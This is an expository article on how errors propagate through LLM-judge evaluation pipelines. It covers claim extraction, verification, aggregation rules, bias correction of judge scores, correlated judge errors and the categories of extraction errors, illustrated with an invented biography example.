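# Error propagation in model-based evaluation split into claim extraction, verification and aggregation

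## How an evaluation is split into steps

In model-based evaluation, a language model grades text, usually text that another language model wrote. Laboratories use it to estimate how often their systems get facts wrong, to compare systems, and to supply a reward signal in training. Human graders can do the same work, but they are slow and hiring them costs money. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, paid about $4 for each short biography that annotators checked against Wikipedia.

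In whole-text judgment, also called holistic judging, the grading model reads a text and returns one verdict on all of it. The evaluator can instead build a pipeline, in which a model lists the separate statements in the text, a model checks each statement against evidence, and a formula turns the verdicts into a score. Each step works on the previous step's output, so an early mistake reaches the later steps and sometimes the final score, which is called error propagation.

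One reason to split an evaluation into steps is that long answers are rarely all right or all wrong. In the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues collected, a sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. An evaluator who gives each text a single verdict can fail any text that contains an unsupported statement, but then two biographies both score zero even if a source supports two thirds of the statements in one and a tenth in the other. Adding a "partly supported" label doesn't help much, since annotators tend to disagree about what counts as partial.

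### One biography, step by step

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) divides the standard pipeline into four stages: decompose, retrieve, verify and aggregate. The example below takes a short text through these stages. The botanist in the text and the encyclopedia article used as evidence are both invented.

> Ilse Marrow was a Scottish botanist, born in Perth in 1904. She studied at the University of Edinburgh and joined the staff of the city's botanic garden in 1929. She led two expeditions to Nepal. Her book *Alpine Mosses* came out in 1951, and in 1960 she received a medal from the Linnean Society.

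**Extraction** (the papers mostly call it decomposition) turns the text into a list of claims, each a single checkable statement. A checker who hasn't seen the previous sentence can't tell from "She led two expeditions" who led them or where, so the extractor writes "Ilse Marrow led two expeditions to Nepal". This rewriting is called decontextualization, and it produces a self-contained claim. The extractor also decides how finely to divide the text. In the example below, it keeps the medal and its date in one claim but splits the book and its date into two, and nothing in the text shows which is right.

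Extraction methods differ on both points. Hu and colleagues ran two of them on the same three sentences about the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft. The method from FActScore produced eight claims, including "Another factor is its ability to meet the needs of the Russian military", which nobody could check in isolation. The method from VeriScore, a later metric that aims to keep only verifiable claims, produced five and dropped the last sentence.

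**Retrieval** finds evidence for each claim. Hu and colleagues fetched the top three Wikipedia articles or the top ten Google results, depending on the dataset. For biographies, *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses the five best pieces of evidence from Wikipedia. For Marrow, we assume that every search returns the one encyclopedia article.

**Verification** pairs each claim with its evidence and asks a model, the verifier, whether the evidence supports the claim. Many verifiers return a score between 0 and 1. When Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, for instance, the score was the probability that the model gave to the word "Supported". The scores below are invented too, and a claim that scores above 0.5 counts as supported.

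| No. | Claim | What the article contains | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ilse Marrow was Scottish. | Scottish | 0.95 | supported |
| 2 | Ilse Marrow was a botanist. | botanist | 0.95 | supported |
| 3 | Ilse Marrow was born in Perth. | born in Perth | 0.95 | supported |
| 4 | Ilse Marrow was born in 1904. | born in 1904 | 0.95 | supported |
| 5 | Ilse Marrow studied at the University of Edinburgh. | degree from Edinburgh | 0.95 | supported |
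| 6 | Ilse Marrow joined the staff of Edinburgh's botanic garden in 1929. | on the garden's staff from 1929 | 0.95 | supported |
| 7 | Ilse Marrow led two expeditions to Nepal. | a single expedition to Nepal | 0.10 | unsupported |
| 8 | Ilse Marrow wrote a book called *Alpine Mosses*. | author of *Alpine Mosses* | 0.95 | supported |
| 9 | Ilse Marrow's *Alpine Mosses* came out in 1951. | published 1951 | 0.95 | supported |
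| 10 | Ilse Marrow received a medal from the Linnean Society in 1960. | no medal | 0.30 | unsupported |

Claims 7 and 10 fail for different reasons. The article contradicts the claim about the second expedition but doesn't mention the medal, which Marrow may well have received. A verifier with two labels treats both claims alike. *Stick to What You Know* uses two labels when it builds training data but three labels (true, false, and not known) when it evaluates models. The distinction matters in practice. When Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people, they found support for three outside Wikipedia.

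**Aggregation** combines the verdicts. The simplest rule divides the number of supported claims by the number extracted, which gives the text's factual precision. For Marrow, this is 8/10, or 0.80.

### FActScore, the model for later pipelines

Most current pipelines descend from FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023. Suppose an answer contains $n$ claims, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the chosen source of knowledge, such as Wikipedia, supports the $i$-th claim and 0 if not. The score of that answer is

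$$f = \frac{z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_n}{n}.$$

A system's score is the average of $f$ over the prompts it answers. Refusals therefore carry no penalty, and neither do omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that makes only accurate claims but omits how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

The definition rests on three assumptions, and the paper itself supplies cases where they strain.

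1. *Whether the source supports a claim is not debatable.* When two annotators disagreed about a claim, about 70% of the disagreements came down to real room for argument. Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer has "(inventor)" in its title, yet the metal detector he is known for had been invented decades earlier.
2. *All claims weigh the same.* In the Marrow example, her birthplace counts for as much as her expeditions.
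3. *The source does not contradict itself.* Wikipedia gives two different starting years for Tim Fischer's term as Australia's ambassador to the Holy See.

Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because the assumptions hold fairly well there. Annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of labels, depending on the system. The second of the three assumptions looks weakest to me for text other than a list of facts about a person.

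Evidence against weighting every claim equally predates FActScore. *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (2022) broke political claims into yes-or-no questions and tested whether the answers add up to the right verdict. In one case where the questions did not matter equally, two answers were "yes" and two were "no", which averages to half-true, but professional fact-checkers rated the claim barely-true.

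For the human-annotated results, Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted the claim lists and annotators corrected them, splitting claims in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. A separate group of annotators then labelled each claim.

| System | Factual precision | Claims per answer | Prompts declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 26.3 | 0.5% |
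| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 34.7 | 14.2% |
| PerplexityAI (with web search) | 71.5% | 40.8 | 9.3% |

These scores are for systems from 2022 and 2023 and don't measure current ones, but they show how much small decisions in the procedure can affect a result. Annotators had a third label, "irrelevant", for claims that were off topic or depended on an earlier claim that had failed. For example, if Wikipedia doesn't support the claim that an actor appeared in a programme, it hardly matters that the programme is a TV show. The published label shares imply that irrelevant claims stayed in the denominator and so lowered the system's score. Without them, PerplexityAI's score would be about 85%.

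Min and colleagues also automated the procedure, and their best variants came within two points of the human scores. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes several later designs: SAFE searches the web to check each claim, VeriFastScore trains one small model to extract and verify claims in roughly a single pass, and FaStFact skips the search where the model is already confident. In *EAVer*, Yu (2026) still describes a fixed sequence of separately prompted modules as the common arrangement, and proposes a single agent that groups related claims and reuses evidence among them.

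AI laboratories use the same design. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's o3 model listed the factual claims in each answer, and other instances of o3 checked them in batches of ten using a browsing tool. The checking instances also received the original prompt and answer, so a claim containing "she" without saying who she was caused less of a problem than it would for a verifier that sees only the claim.

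### Rules for combining the verdicts

The share of claims that are supported is one of several aggregation rules. The others are useful when an evaluator wants a label for the whole text, or when the verifier returns scores rather than plain verdicts.

The *all must pass* rule labels a text as supported only if every claim in it is supported. *WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used this rule to derive labels for Wikipedia sentences from human labels on their claims. Annotators found 56% of the claims supported, but only 33% of the sentences were supported under this rule. The sentences had three claims each on average.

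The *minimum* gives the text the score of its weakest claim. The *harmonic mean* of $n$ scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ is

$$H = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/s_i},$$

which low scores pull down much harder than they pull down an ordinary average. With plain 0-or-1 verdicts the distinction disappears: a single zero brings both the minimum and the harmonic mean to zero, exactly as under "all must pass".

Based on the scores in the table, the share of supported claims in Marrow's biography is 0.80, the harmonic mean of the scores is 0.46 and the minimum is 0.10. The biography also fails the "all must pass" rule. Hu and colleagues call a text supported when its harmonic mean exceeds 0.5, so they would reject this biography.

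The harmonic mean is a compromise. Kamoi and colleagues thought the minimum more intuitive but found it quite sensitive to mistakes by either the extractor or the verifier. For example, suppose all ten claims in a text are supported, but the verifier gives nine of them a score of 0.95 and wrongly gives the tenth 0.20. The text fails if the scores are combined by taking the minimum, which is 0.20, but passes with the harmonic mean, which is 0.69.

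The choice of aggregation rule can also change how much a model appears to have improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it makes more claims per answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the stricter measure, which is whether an answer contains any error.

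### Criteria in place of claims

Much grading has nothing to do with facts as such. An evaluator may want to know whether medical advice mentions the warning signs, or whether a research report answers the question. The usual tool is a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, and the arithmetic is the same. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, define the score of an answer under a rubric of $K$ criteria as a weighted sum,

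$$S = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_K v_K,$$

where $v_k$ is 1 if the verifier finds that the answer meets the $k$-th criterion and 0 if not, and the weights add up to 1. According to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), existing graders typically set every weight to $1/K$, which makes the score the share of criteria met. FActScore's second assumption comes along with it. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an answer that gets the capital of France wrong outscores a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

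Unlike extracted claims, the criteria in a rubric exist before the answer does. Two answers to the same prompt are therefore checked against the same $K$ criteria, whereas one biography can yield 17 claims and another 60. But a model often writes the rubric.

In both kinds of grading, each step is simpler for a model than the full judgment. A verifier checking where Marrow studied needs one passage and one comparison, while a model judging the whole biography has to make ten comparisons and decide how much two failures matter. But the extractor can omit the medal, the search can return passages about a different Marrow, the verifier can wrongly accept the second expedition, and the aggregation rule can give a birthplace as much weight as a career. Whether splitting improves the evaluation depends on whether the accuracy gained on single claims outweighs the errors the extra steps introduce.

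## The arithmetic of chained errors

A verifier can mistakenly reject a claim that the evidence supports or pass a claim that the evidence doesn't support. Its sensitivity $s$ is the share of supported claims that it passes, and its specificity $c$ is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. The examples below use an invented verifier with $s = 0.95$ and $c = 0.90$, and they assume that the extractor lists the claims correctly unless otherwise noted.

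### Errors under the share-supported rule

Take 100 claims, of which the evidence supports 80. The verifier passes 95% of those 80, which is 76 claims, and wrongly passes 10% of the other 20, which is 2 claims. The score comes out at 0.78 instead of 0.80. In general, if the true factual precision is $p$, the expected score $q$ is

$$q = ps + (1-p)(1-c).$$

| True precision | Supported claims passed, per 100 claims | Unsupported claims passed, per 100 claims | Expected score |
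|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 47.5 | 5.0 | 0.525 |
| 0.667 | 63.3 | 3.3 | 0.667 |
| 0.80 | 76.0 | 2.0 | 0.780 |
| 0.98 | 93.1 | 0.2 | 0.933 |
| 1.00 | 95.0 | 0 | 0.950 |

At a true precision of 2/3, wrong rejections and wrong passes are equally common, so they cancel and the score is correct, even though the verifier has misjudged almost 7 claims in every 100. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula for this point as $(1-c)/(2-s-c)$. The score is too high when true precision is below this point and too low when it is above. Our verifier would have scored the ChatGPT biographies of 2023, whose true precision was 58.3%, at about 59.6%, and would score a system that makes no mistakes at 95%.

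The formula is equivalent to $q = (s+c-1)p + (1-c)$, a straight line with slope $s+c-1$. Here the slope is 0.85, so two systems that truly differ by 10 points appear to differ by 8.5 points. Their order stays the same, provided the verifier has the same $s$ and $c$ for both.

The compression is mild, but it has a large effect on the measured error rates of accurate systems. Suppose a developer halves a system's error rate from 2% to 1%. The measured error rate falls by only about an eighth, from 6.7% to 5.85%, because most of the measured errors are supported claims that the verifier rejected. These account for 4.9 of the original 6.7 percentage points. As systems become more accurate, the verifier's sensitivity matters more and its specificity matters less.

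### Why strict rules compound errors

If a verifier's mistakes on different claims are independent, a text with $n$ claims, $k$ of them unsupported, passes the "all must pass" rule with probability

$$s^{\,n-k}(1-c)^k.$$

A fully correct answer with 30 claims therefore passes with probability $0.95^{30}$, about 21%. With 10 claims the figure is 60%, and with 3 it is 86%. To pass the 30-claim answer 90% of the time, the verifier would need a sensitivity of about 99.65%.

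Length alone now lowers the pass rate, which complicates comparisons between systems that write answers of different lengths. GPT-5.5's answers improved much less than its individual claims did. Real errors may explain this, but a verifier that wrongly rejects a fixed share of claims would produce the same pattern.

Suppose that half of a system's 30-claim answers are fully correct and the other half contain exactly one unsupported claim. Answers with an unsupported claim pass about 2.3% of the time. The overall pass rate is then 12%, although 50% of the answers are fully correct. If a second system gets 60% of its answers fully correct, its pass rate is 14%, so a true difference of 10 points shrinks to less than 2. The strict rule is therefore a poor way to estimate how many answers are correct, though it still works as a filter, since about nine in ten of the answers that pass are fully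 correct.

Averaging reduces the effect of the same mistakes for two reasons. First, one wrong rejection among 30 claims lowers the text's score by about 3 points instead of changing the whole verdict, and a wrong pass elsewhere can offset it. Second, independent mistakes even out over many claims. For a fully correct 30-claim text, the standard deviation of the score is about 4 points, and for the average over 100 such texts it is 0.4 points. Adding more texts reduces only this random variation, while the expected score stays at 0.95.

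With a cut-off of 0.5, the minimum behaves like the strict rule, and the 21% figure still applies. The harmonic mean depends on how confident the verifier is when it is wrong. The table below is for a fully correct text of 30 claims, where each claim the verifier accepts scores 0.95 and the text passes if the harmonic mean exceeds 0.5.

| Score of a wrongly rejected claim | Wrong rejections the text can survive | Chance that the text passes |
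|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 7 | over 99.9% |
| 0.10 | 3 | 94% |
| 0.02 | 0 | 21% |

If a verifier's scores cluster near 0 and 1, the harmonic mean again works like an "all must pass" rule. A verifier that avoids extreme scores can make the test too lenient. If it gives unsupported claims a score of 0.20, a text with seven of them among its 30 claims still passes.

### Is reliability the product of the step accuracies?

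Papers on multi-step AI systems often state that the reliability of a chain is the product of the accuracies of its steps. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), for example, calculates that a model that is right 99% of the time at each step completes 10 steps without error 90.4% of the time and 100 steps 36.6% of the time. *GraphFlow* (2026) uses an observed success rate of 97.08% per call in clinical workflows to project success rates of 86% for five calls and 74% for ten.

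For evaluation pipelines, the calculation appears in a review of AI judges in health care. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, examined 49 studies and found none that quantified error propagation. They then imagined three GPT-4 judges in sequence, which check a hospital discharge summary for factual accuracy, medication safety and clarity. They set each judge's accuracy at 85%, roughly in line with the agreement between judges and experts on structured tasks. The chance of at least one error is

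$$1 - 0.85^3 = 0.39.$$

The MedJUDGE framework limits compound error to 0.30, even for the least risky uses. Its recommended maximum is three stages. The example in the paper proposing MedJUDGE stays within that maximum but still exceeds the error limit.

The 39% figure assumes that the judges err independently. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives bounds that hold without that assumption. If the final result is correct exactly when every step is correct, the chain can't be more reliable than its least reliable step, or less reliable than 1 minus the sum of the steps' error rates. For three steps at 85%, the chain's reliability is therefore between 55% and 85%. The chance of at least one error is 45% if no two judges ever err on the same summary and 15% if all three always err together, so the 39% figure is near the pessimistic end.

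Shared errors therefore make a chain of this kind more reliable than the product suggests, because the mistakes pile up on fewer texts. Li and colleagues write that correlation increases the compound error, but their own formula gives the opposite result. With an error rate $e$, $k$ judges and a correlation $r$ between their errors, it is

$$1-(1-e)^k\left[1 + r\,\frac{k(k-1)}{2}\,\frac{e}{1-e}\right],$$

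which falls from 0.39 to about 0.19 when $r$ rises from 0 to 0.6.

The calculation also assumes that no later step repairs or cancels an earlier mistake, but cancellation is common in a claim pipeline. If the verifier wrongly accepts Marrow's second expedition to Nepal and wrongly rejects her birthplace, the two mistakes cancel and the biography still scores 0.80. The product rule gives the chance that there are no mistakes at all, which matters for an "all must pass" rule but is a poor guide to an average. With 30 supported claims, our verifier makes at least one mistake 79% of the time, yet the expected score is only 5 points too low.

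Repair needs a check between the steps. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) models one in which a checker flags a share $a$ of wrong results and repairs a share $r$ of those, but also flags a share $f$ of correct results and damages a share $b$ of those. A step with accuracy $u$ then has the accuracy

$$u' = u(1-fb) + (1-u)ar.$$

The check helps only if $(1-u)ar$ is larger than $ufb$, which is hard to achieve when a step is already accurate. For example, suppose a step is right 95% of the time, and a checker catches 60% of errors and repairs 80% of those. If the checker also queries 10% of the correct results and spoils 30% of those, accuracy drops from 95% to 94.6%. A second model that reviews a verifier's verdicts can lower accuracy in the same way.

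### When one step changes the next

A more serious difficulty is that a step's accuracy depends on its input. Developers often measure each component on clean inputs, but in the pipeline it receives whatever the previous component produced. In a small pilot with an acknowledged confound, *Planner-as-Router* (2026) compared the product of separately measured accuracies with the accuracy of whole workflows. For workflows that used only the strongest class of models, the product was 43.1% and the measured accuracy was 27.8%. The pilot is too small to estimate the gap reliably, but it is plausible that the product overestimates workflow accuracy.

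*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studies a chain of agents that write financial analysis. The probability that an error escapes detection rose from 24.6% at the first handover to 89.3% at the last, because each agent turned checkable figures into confident prose. Adding a check at the end of the chain reduced the share of errors that survived only from 60.7% to 58.4%.

Claim pipelines are shorter, but a verifier that is given only the claim has the same limitation. Suppose the extractor turns "She led two expeditions to Nepal" into "Ilse Marrow led an expedition to Nepal". The encyclopedia article supports that claim, so the verifier correctly passes it and the biography's score rises from 0.80 to 0.90. The score is wrong even though every step after extraction worked correctly, so improving $s$ or $c$ would not fix it.

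Dividing the work differently can also change how accurate each part is. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, gave a model five linked tax decisions and varied only how many separate workers handled them. In 200 runs of each arrangement, one worker got 72% of the cases right, two or three workers got 83%, and five workers got 77%. If each decision had a fixed accuracy, multiplying those accuracies would predict the same result for every arrangement.

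The step at which runs first went wrong also changed. With one worker, 23 of the 56 failed runs first went wrong at the choice of jurisdiction. With five, 39 of the 46 failures first appeared at the final decision, where the last worker had to reconcile the others' results. The study used only 40 distinct cases, and none of the planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing, so the peak in the middle may be noise. Still, Santos treats the product of step accuracies only as a reference point, which seems right. Observed accuracy can be higher than the product when errors cluster on the same hard cases, or lower when handovers add errors. Hu and colleagues model the related trade-off between the accuracy gained and the noise added by splitting.

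### Shared errors and averages

When the final score is an average, correlation between the verifier's mistakes doesn't change the expected score, because $q = ps + (1-p)(1-c)$ holds whether or not the mistakes are independent. But it does remove much of the damping that averaging provides.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that every wrong rejection comes from a failed search. For 5% of texts, the search returns an article about a different Marrow and the verifier rejects every claim. For the other 95%, the verifier makes no mistakes. Fully correct texts still average 0.95, and under "all must pass", 95% of them pass instead of 21%. But the standard deviation of a single text's score is 22 points instead of 4, and 30 claims from one text give the evaluator no more information about the verifier's errors than a single claim would.

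Kish's formula for the effective sample size covers the cases in between. If $k$ judgments have an average correlation $\phi$ between their errors, they carry as much information as

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

independent ones. With 30 claims and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to about 3. The 0.3 is only an illustration, but errors of this kind are common between models that judge the same item. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to what a verifier does. The panel included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people.

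The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item in a thousand. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns. Some of the apparent errors may come from sentences that people also interpret differently. Kohli allowed for shared difficulty by simulating easy, medium and hard items separately, but this explained only 6.8% of the shortfall.

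*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports something similar for ten open-weight judges, whose votes were worth 3.51 independent ones. Changing the model family or prompt style didn't remove the shared errors. An evaluator who asks several verifiers about each claim and takes the majority should therefore expect a modest gain. If three judges are each wrong 15% of the time and err independently, the majority is wrong 6.1% of the time. Li and colleagues give 5.7%, which leaves out the case where all three err. At a correlation of 0.6, their approximation gives 11.4%.

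Shared errors raise the chance that a chain is free of mistakes but make an average less certain. An evaluator who treats 30 claims, or nine votes, as independent will report error bars that are too narrow.

### Working back to the true score

If an evaluator knows $s$ and $c$, the bias in the share-supported score is reversible. Solving $q = (s+c-1)p + (1-c)$ for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q+c-1}{s+c-1}.$$

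The observed score of 0.78 gives $(0.78 + 0.90 - 1)/0.85 = 0.68/0.85 = 0.80$, the true value. Epidemiologists know the formula as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

In practice $s$ and $c$ come from a calibration set, a sample of items that both people and the model have judged. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, provides an example of this procedure.

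GPT-5.4 classified pairs of points made by different reviewers as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known answers, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity was 0.968. The study used these two figures to correct the model's classifications of 65,704 pairs.

Uncertainty in $s$ and $c$ carries over to the corrected score. Suppose people label 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims, and the verifier then scores a very large number of others. The variance formula from Lee and colleagues gives a 95% interval of about 4 points either way around our corrected 0.80. If the evaluator had instead used the 200 labels on a random sample of claims and ignored the verifier, the interval would be about 5.5 points either way.

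That advantage depends on an accurate verifier. Lee and colleagues estimated the error rates of seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven was accurate enough for correction to beat using the human labels directly, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

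In simulations with $s = 0.9$ and $c = 0.7$, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw score almost never did, except near the crossing point. On Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as judge and a tenth of the data for calibration, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate of six models 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. The correction also stays unbiased when the new texts are more or less accurate than the calibration texts, as long as $s$ and $c$ do not change.

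### Where the correction fails

The formula divides by $s+c-1$, so it magnifies every error in its inputs when the verifier is weak. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case, a judge that caught about a fifth of the failures of deployed transaction agents and reported a failure rate of 0% for one batch. If such a judge never raises a false alarm, the formula turns a perfect observed score into a perfect corrected score, regardless of how many failures there were. Only human labels can then show the actual number. The paper also warns that a detection rate measured per type of failure can't correct a score counted per turn of conversation. Likewise, $s$ and $c$ for single claims can't be put straight into the formula to correct an "all must pass" rate, which needs error rates for whole texts.

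The correction is also unsuitable for a single short text, because it is meant for averages over many claims. If all ten claims in a text pass, our formula gives a precision of $0.90/0.85 = 1.06$, which is impossible.

The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the verifier is equally accurate on every system's claims. Suppose two systems both have a true precision of 0.80, but the second makes mistakes that are more plausible, so that $c$ is 0.80 for its claims. Its observed score is 0.80, and an evaluator who corrects it with the first system's figures gets 0.82, so the second system scores higher only because its errors are harder to spot.

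Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case in the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-subject test. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but both AI judges graded Qwen's answers far more accurately than Gemma's. The raw scores put Gemma behind by 12.7 points under one judge and 11.5 under the other. Correcting both systems with shared error rates widened the false gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with intervals that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each system removed this confident wrong answer, but the intervals were then too wide to be useful.

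Fiedler recommends checking $s+c-1$ for each system before trusting a comparison. In mathematics, where the two systems were almost level, that check found no problem, yet the shared correction still showed Gemma significantly behind. These are small models, and a stronger judge would leave less to correct, but the sign reversal is a good reason to label some output from every system in a comparison.

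### Estimators that use the labels differently

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the Rogan–Gladen formula with prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human labels instead of the judge's score. In the version called PPI++, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \bar y + \lambda\,(q_{\text{new}} - q_{\text{cal}}),$$

where $\bar y$ is the share that people found correct in the calibration set, and $q_{\text{new}}$ and $q_{\text{cal}}$ are the judge's scores on the new items and the calibration items. The weight $\lambda$ approaches zero when the judge is uninformative, so the estimate falls back on the human labels instead of blowing up. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ got the direction right but put the gap at 13 to 15 points, when it was 4.8. It also needs labels for each system, and Lee and colleagues show that the basic form of the method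 becomes biased if the calibration items differ from the new ones in true accuracy.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses constrained maximum likelihood to estimate the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together. The method finds the values that make all the observed labels most probable, while keeping each error rate within a 75% credible interval computed from the human-labelled items. These intervals narrow as human labels accumulate. A second version groups items by the judge's confidence and estimates each group separately.

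They tested both versions on toxic-comment classification and on unsafe answers from Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model. The basic version cut mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. The version with confidence groups cut it by up to about 23% on toxic comments and over 30% on unsafe answers, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce. The gains are useful but not dramatic, and grouping by confidence contributes more than the bounds do.

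Bounds that exclude the judge's true error rates introduce a bias that more data doesn't remove. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, a mistake about the judge's false-alarm rate distorts the estimate most. The same holds for the simple correction formula, where an error in $s$ shifts the result 49 times as much as an equal error in $c$ at a true precision of 0.98. An evaluator of accurate systems should therefore spend most of the labelling budget on supported claims.

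All these estimators take the list of claims as given, so if the extractor drops Marrow's medal or counts her book twice, even a perfect correction recovers the precision of the wrong list.

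## Audits of extracted claims

An evaluator can find the mistakes in a list of claims only by comparing it with its source text. Several studies have done this, some with human readers and some with a model, which required first defining a good claim.

### What counts as a good claim

*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) sets four requirements for the claims in its dataset, which contains 4,956 claims from 500 Chinese answers. Each claim should state a single fact that cannot be split further without losing meaning. It should also be self-contained, keep enough information to stay consistent with the original, and be worth checking, which rules out opinions and common knowledge.

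Even when every claim on a list is good, the extractor may have left something out or stated the same fact twice. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) therefore scores the whole list for completeness, correctness and variety (how little the claims overlap). An extractor that returns the text in one piece scores well on completeness and correctness but gets zero for variety. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) rates each claim for verifiability, faithfulness and clarity, and each sentence's list of claims for coverage and uniqueness.

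Indivisibility is the most contested requirement. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) omit it because there is no natural point at which to stop splitting. A sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York yields one claim per state, but an extractor could split these further into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". They require only that the source text entails the claims (if the text is true, the claims must be true), that the claims cover the text's verifiable content, and that each claim is self-contained.

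### Four kinds of extraction error

Hu and colleagues read the lists of extracted claims from cases where a verifier judged the undivided text correctly but the pipeline did not. They sorted the extraction errors into four categories.

| Error | Original text | Extracted claims |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted context | Because of Imran Khan's criticism of Macron's comments on Islam, France cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistani citizens and deported 118. | One claim about the visas and one about the deportations, neither of which mentions Khan |
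| Ambiguity | Robert Koch discovered the bacterium that causes tuberculosis in 1882. | "The bacterium was discovered in 1882", among others |
| Over-splitting | North America, Europe and Asia surround the Arctic Ocean. | Three claims, one for each continent |
| Altered meaning | Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. | Four claims that one of the men did *not* found one of the institutions |

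One list can contain several errors. The Arctic Ocean list also counts as altered meaning, because the claim that Europe's land masses surround the ocean suggests that Europe alone does. It counts as an omission too, because the extractor dropped the ocean's location in the far north.

Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels to estimate how common each error is. GPT-4o's instructions included worked examples that OpenAI's o1-preview drafted and the researchers refined. A human check of 100 lists found 83% agreement with GPT-4o.

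FActScore's extractor, built to produce small claims, splits text too finely far more often than VeriScore's, which is built to produce checkable claims and more often omits context. On the longest answers in the study, FActScore's method produced about 58 claims per answer and VeriScore's about 23. Ambiguity is more common when the input is a single statement than when it is a whole answer, especially with FActScore's method, which keeps dividing text that is already short.

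With 17% disagreement, the exact frequencies are uncertain, but the methods differ as one would expect from their designs. Over-splitting is also partly a matter of taste. Hu and colleagues fault one list for stating the Su-57's delays and its budget constraints separately, which is what FActScore is meant to do. Still, the categories seem to capture real faults, because asking a model to rewrite the lists with these categories in mind made the pipelines more accurate.

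### How each error misleads the verifier

If France did cancel the visas and deport people, but for a different reason than the sentence about Khan gives, the sentence would be false. It would still score 2 out of 2, because the evidence supports both extracted claims. As with Marrow's second expedition to Nepal, the extractor would have dropped the false part.

Dropping the word "only" has the same effect. Suppose a biography wrongly describes Ilse Marrow as the only member of the botanic garden's staff to visit Nepal. If the extractor writes "Ilse Marrow, a member of the garden's staff, visited Nepal", the encyclopedia article supports the extracted claim even though the original was false. *VeriFact* (2025) checks for losses of this kind by using a model to look for relations of time or contingency that the extracted claims omit, and to add claims that state them.

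A claim without a clear referent causes problems earlier, during the search for evidence. "The bacterium was discovered in 1882" doesn't name the bacterium, so the search may return results about a different one. The claim is true of the tuberculosis bacterium, but the verifier will reject it if the results describe a species discovered in another year. If the original text gave the wrong date for tuberculosis, the claim could still pass because that date happens to be right for another species.

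When an extractor drops a condition from a claim, the verifier can reject correct advice or accept false advice, which is especially serious in medicine. Suppose an answer correctly states that adults without kidney disease can take ibuprofen for a certain pain, and the extractor shortens this to "Adults can take ibuprofen for the pain". The verifier finds a guideline that warns kidney patients against ibuprofen and rejects the claim. If another answer wrongly states that patients can take ibuprofen even if they have kidney disease, and the extractor writes "Patients can take ibuprofen", the verifier finds general support for the drug and accepts the dangerous advice.

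Some pipelines adapt claim extraction to specialised fields. *MedScore* (2025) introduces an extraction method for free-form medical answers. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of financial agents, requires every claim to keep the key qualifiers and stated period of the original. Only evidence about the same period can refute a claim.

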